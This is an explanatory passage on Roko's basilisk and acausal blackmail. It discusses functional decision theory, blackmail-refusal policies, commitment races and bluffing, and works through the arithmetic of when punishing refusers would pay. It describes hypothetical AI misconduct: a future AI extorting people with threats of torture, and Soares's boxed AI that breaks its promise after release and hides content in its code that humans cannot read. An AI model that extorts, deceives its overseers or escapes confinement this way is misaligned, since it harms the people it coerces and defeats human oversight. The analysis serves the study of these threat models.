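In the worked example, a policy of punishing refusers benefits the AI once about 1 per cent of people give in. If nobody gives in, *p* is 0, and the AI loses 1 for each person and gains nothing. People can therefore counter an AI that chooses policies with their own policy of refusing. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people should accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had proved this formally. *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as writing later that, according to his decision theories, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)".

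### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1 million to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the victim will pay.

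A CDT agent that receives the demand pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, has the agent consider what would happen if its decision procedure returned "refuse" in response to the demand. The blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and not started the program. An FDT agent would therefore refuse, so it never receives the demand.

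If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, an FDT agent may receive a demand after all. Suppose she wrongly starts the program against 0.09 per cent of refusers. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while an agent that pays loses $1,000 every time, so the FDT agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. Once her error rate is above 0.1 per cent, it pays. (The paper's example of such a rate is 0.011 per cent, evidently a misprint for 0.11.)

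Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described an earlier version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher demands $100 million from a share-trading AI and threatens to release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million if it refuses. When the demand is this large, refusing is the better policy unless the researcher wrongly attacks more than two in three refusers.

FDT recommends refusing a threat only when the threatener would usually not have threatened someone who would refuse. The AI has less reason to avoid such people than the blackmailer does. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1 million if they don't, so she has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that her victim will pay. The AI gains 100 times as much from a helper as it loses by carrying out a punishment, so it can gain overall even if many of the people it threatens never give in.

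Whether refusing protects a person depends on how well the AI can tell people apart. If it can predict each person separately, it gains nothing by punishing someone who would have refused whatever it did. If it has a single policy for everybody, it may punish that person too, because the threat works on others who are easier to frighten.

### Is refusing rational?

Many philosophers think FDT gives bad advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who threatens to ruin someone unless they make a single payment of $1. He calls it insane for the victim to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because this victim is already being blackmailed. He also thinks agents can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse under CDT too, and a blackmailer who knew this would look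 for another victim.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* offers a harsher example. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she did predict this and that the bomb is there. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because an agent disposed to take it would almost never have found a bomb inside. MacAskill thinks an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

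These objections also count against the AI's carrying out its threat, since the AI also knows what each option will bring when it deals with someone who has refused. By MacAskill's principle, it should let that person go. Anyone who thinks a victim should give in once the demand has arrived, because only the remaining consequences matter, should also think the AI has no reason to punish once the person has refused. The basilisk requires an AI that sticks to its policy of punishing even when punishment has become pointless, and people who don't stick to a policy of refusing.

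That combination is plausible because people are bad at resisting threats. Wei Dai points out that many give in to unsupported threats of hell, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might do better by publicly changing its own goals so that giving in to blackmail became a large loss in itself, which would give blackmailers a reason to leave it alone. Humans can't rewrite their goals this way. Even the AI would have trouble defining blackmail narrowly enough, since it might still want to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

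### Who commits first?

The AI might also commit to punishing refusers whatever people do, so that refusing no longer protects them. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, called this general problem a commitment race. Each side does better if it commits before considering what the other will do, because the other then has to adapt. Both may therefore rush into commitments that conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same worry about AI agents in general, since a mechanism that lets them make binding promises may also let them make credible threats.

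The winner of such a race between people and a future AI depends on which side treats the other's choice as fixed, not on which side exists first. The AI has no use for threats if it treats people's refusal as fixed, but people help if they treat its threat as fixed.

Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents would not get into these races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would earn that player slightly less than $5 on average. Committing to the demand earlier would not help the other player, because Yudkowsky would respond the same way. Under this policy he sometimes gets nothing when he could have had $4, but nobody has a reason to demand more than half.

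The same approach would succeed in the worked example, where the AI gets nothing if it makes no threat. People would not have to refuse every time, because threatening them would leave the AI worse off as long as each of them gave in with a probability below 1/101. But this only removes the AI's incentive to make the threat. If the AI had already committed itself to the threat regardless of how people would respond, at least 99 per cent of them would refuse and suffer for it.

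Kokotajlo replied that he expected truly rational agents to handle such cases well, but was not confident that the AIs people actually build would. He added that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, but may still meet agents already committed to hurting it. Another commenter pointed out that a bully can reason just as Yudkowsky does, and refuse to compromise for fear of losing bargaining power. Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like. Nobody has yet formalized a decision theory that is immune to blackmail.

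### Bluffing

Even if some people give in, the AI may not need to punish the rest. In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong discussion, one user argued that an agent which never gives in to blackmail will not attract any. Another replied that a superhuman predictor which makes a threat must have calculated that it might succeed. The first user answered that expecting someone might give in is different from carrying out the threat when they don't.

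Yudkowsky argued similarly in his 2014 Reddit comment that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have people believe its threat without using any resources to carry it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that the cooperation is mutual. For the AI, defecting means not torturing anybody. It still gets the 100 from each person it frightened into helping, and it saves the 1 it would have used to punish each person who refused.

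But if people could foresee that the AI's policy was to bluff, they would not be frightened, and the AI would lose their help. An AI that reasons like a UDT agent would take this into account, so it would bluff only if people could not tell a bluff from a real threat.

### How much does a person need to know?

Nate Soares has told a story about an AI that cares only about making paperclips. A human has it locked in a box and is willing to release it in return for half the universe later, which would go to humanity. The human reads its code without fully understanding it and estimates a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its word. That works out to a quarter of the universe on average, which seems a good deal, so the human opens the box. Much later, the AI considers whether the human would have kept it locked up if it had been going to break its promise. It sees that the human was "just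 guessing" and would have released it whether it was honest or treacherous, so it keeps everything.

Soares's story is about a promise, but the same reasoning applies to a threat that the AI would lose something by carrying out. Soares adds that the AI might hide something in its code that another superintelligence could read but a human could not. It could then deal honestly with minds that could check on it and still cheat the human. He also suspects that anyone who understood such a mind well enough to bargain with it could build a friendly AI instead.

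Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. Yet it isn't obvious that the AI needs people to know very much. Suppose that a share *p* of people would help if they expected punishment. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a person expects punishment when the AI really will punish refusers, and *q*₀ the probability that they expect it when the AI will not. If the AI punishes, a share *p* × *q*₁ of people help and it has to punish everyone else. If it doesn't, a share *p* × *q*₀ help anyway. For each person, the advantage of punishing is therefore

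100*p*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) − (1 − *p* × *q*₁).

When people predict the AI perfectly, *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₀ is 0, and the formula reduces to the earlier 101*p* − 1. When people are only guessing, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, so the first term is zero and punishing is a pure loss, as in the earlier case where 30 per cent of people helped out of fear whatever the AI did.

But a small difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ can be enough to change the result:

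| Share who would give in if they expected punishment | Share who expect it when the AI will not punish | How much higher the second share must be when it will |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 10% | 10% | 9.8 percentage points |
| 2% | 10% | 49 percentage points |

If half of those who expected punishment would give in, the AI would need only a very slight connection between what people expect and what it will do. The argument from ignorance therefore has to show that there is almost no connection, which is a stronger claim than that people can't predict a superintelligence well. The table also shows that refusal and ignorance reinforce each other, since people's predictions have to be much more accurate if few of them would give in.

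A benevolent AI would need far more accurate predictions, because it counts the suffering of the people it punishes as its own loss. With the figures in the table's first row, it could not justify the original punishment even if everyone foresaw it. If it threatened a loss of 20 instead, and this frightened people just as much, the share who expected punishment would have to rise from 60 to about 86 per cent.

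There could be a slight connection, because a person and an AI might both think through the argument for punishing refusers, and both are more likely to accept it if it is a good argument. But the AI can then ask whether people's expectations depended on its decision. A person who has followed only the general argument would expect the same thing whether the AI goes on to punish or decides at this point to save its resources. If so, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal after all. This seems to be the better argument, though it doesn't provide a measurement.

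FDT gives no clear way to tell whether two processes are connected in the sense it requires. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever a familiar calculator would not, and omits it whenever the familiar one would show it. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country, and he thinks there is no deeper fact to discover. It is harder still to say whether somebody's rough idea of a superintelligence is connected, in FDT's sense, with the superintelligence's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out such connections from observation may be the largest open problem for their theory.

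### Threats that backfire

The formula also assumes that people who expect punishment either help or do nothing, but they might try to stop the AI. In the discussion of Roko's post, a commenter called Gerard predicted that threats of torture would produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the Singularity Institute's gates rather than more donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

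If each opponent sets the AI back as much as a helper advances it, and fear creates as many opponents as helpers, the AI gains nothing from frightening people, even if they predict its actions perfectly. It wouldn't want to bluff either, and it would do better if nobody thought about the threat.

Some people have proposed threatening the AI in return. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* described Rolf Nelson's idea that people could commit to building thousands of other AIs, which would simulate the blackmailer and punish it if it tortured anyone. Another user objected that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them, which is what people hold against the basilisk. The plan would also face the problem of knowledge in reverse, since the AI would have to believe that people would carry it out.

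### Worry and compliance

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers, 5.1 per cent of those who answered the questions about the basilisk thought Roko's argument was correct, and another 23.1 per cent thought it was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions didn't apply. About a fifth had felt some anxiety about it, though more than half of these chose the answer "only because I worry about everything". About 94 per cent had never worried about it for longer than an hour, while six people had worried for nine months or more.

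These figures are evidence that people worried, not that they did what the AI would want. The nearest thing to evidence that they did is that people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey's organiser suspected that this was because people who worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general. The most common donation among the worriers was $10, whereas Roko's AI wanted everything they could spare. A survey also can't show whether anyone's fear depends on what a future AI will really do, and it is that dependence that would give the AI a motive to carry out its threat.

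Two more recent LessWrong posts by the same user argue that the case against acausal extortion is inconclusive. The author feared that a resolution to refuse might come too late for someone who had already thought about the threat, and that the threat might work even on someone without a very accurate picture of the AI. The AI could also save resources by punishing people in only a small, random selection of the possible worlds in which it exists. The author took the number of people deeply disturbed by the idea as a sign that the policy would benefit the AI. But those people would be just as disturbed if no AI ever punished anybody, so their distress raises *q*₀ as much as *q*₁.

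Most of the replies were versions of the arguments above. One user wrote that someone who had only philosophised, without doing anything like the mathematics of how the AI would model them, knew far too little, and that the AI would know this. Another argued that giving in to the agents most inclined to extortion would encourage others to try it. The author was not reassured, and admitted that faced with a terrible enough punishment, "I might have to give in". The site's usual advice, given in *worrying less about acausal extortion*, is that such threats don't work on humans and that, if there were exceptions, thinking about them would probably do more harm than good.

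One commenter suggested making progress by writing a program, at least in outline, that concludes that a distant agent is blackmailing it, and then checking each step of its reasoning. The program would have to justify believing that this particular blackmailer exists and giving its threat more weight than everything that other possible agents might do.
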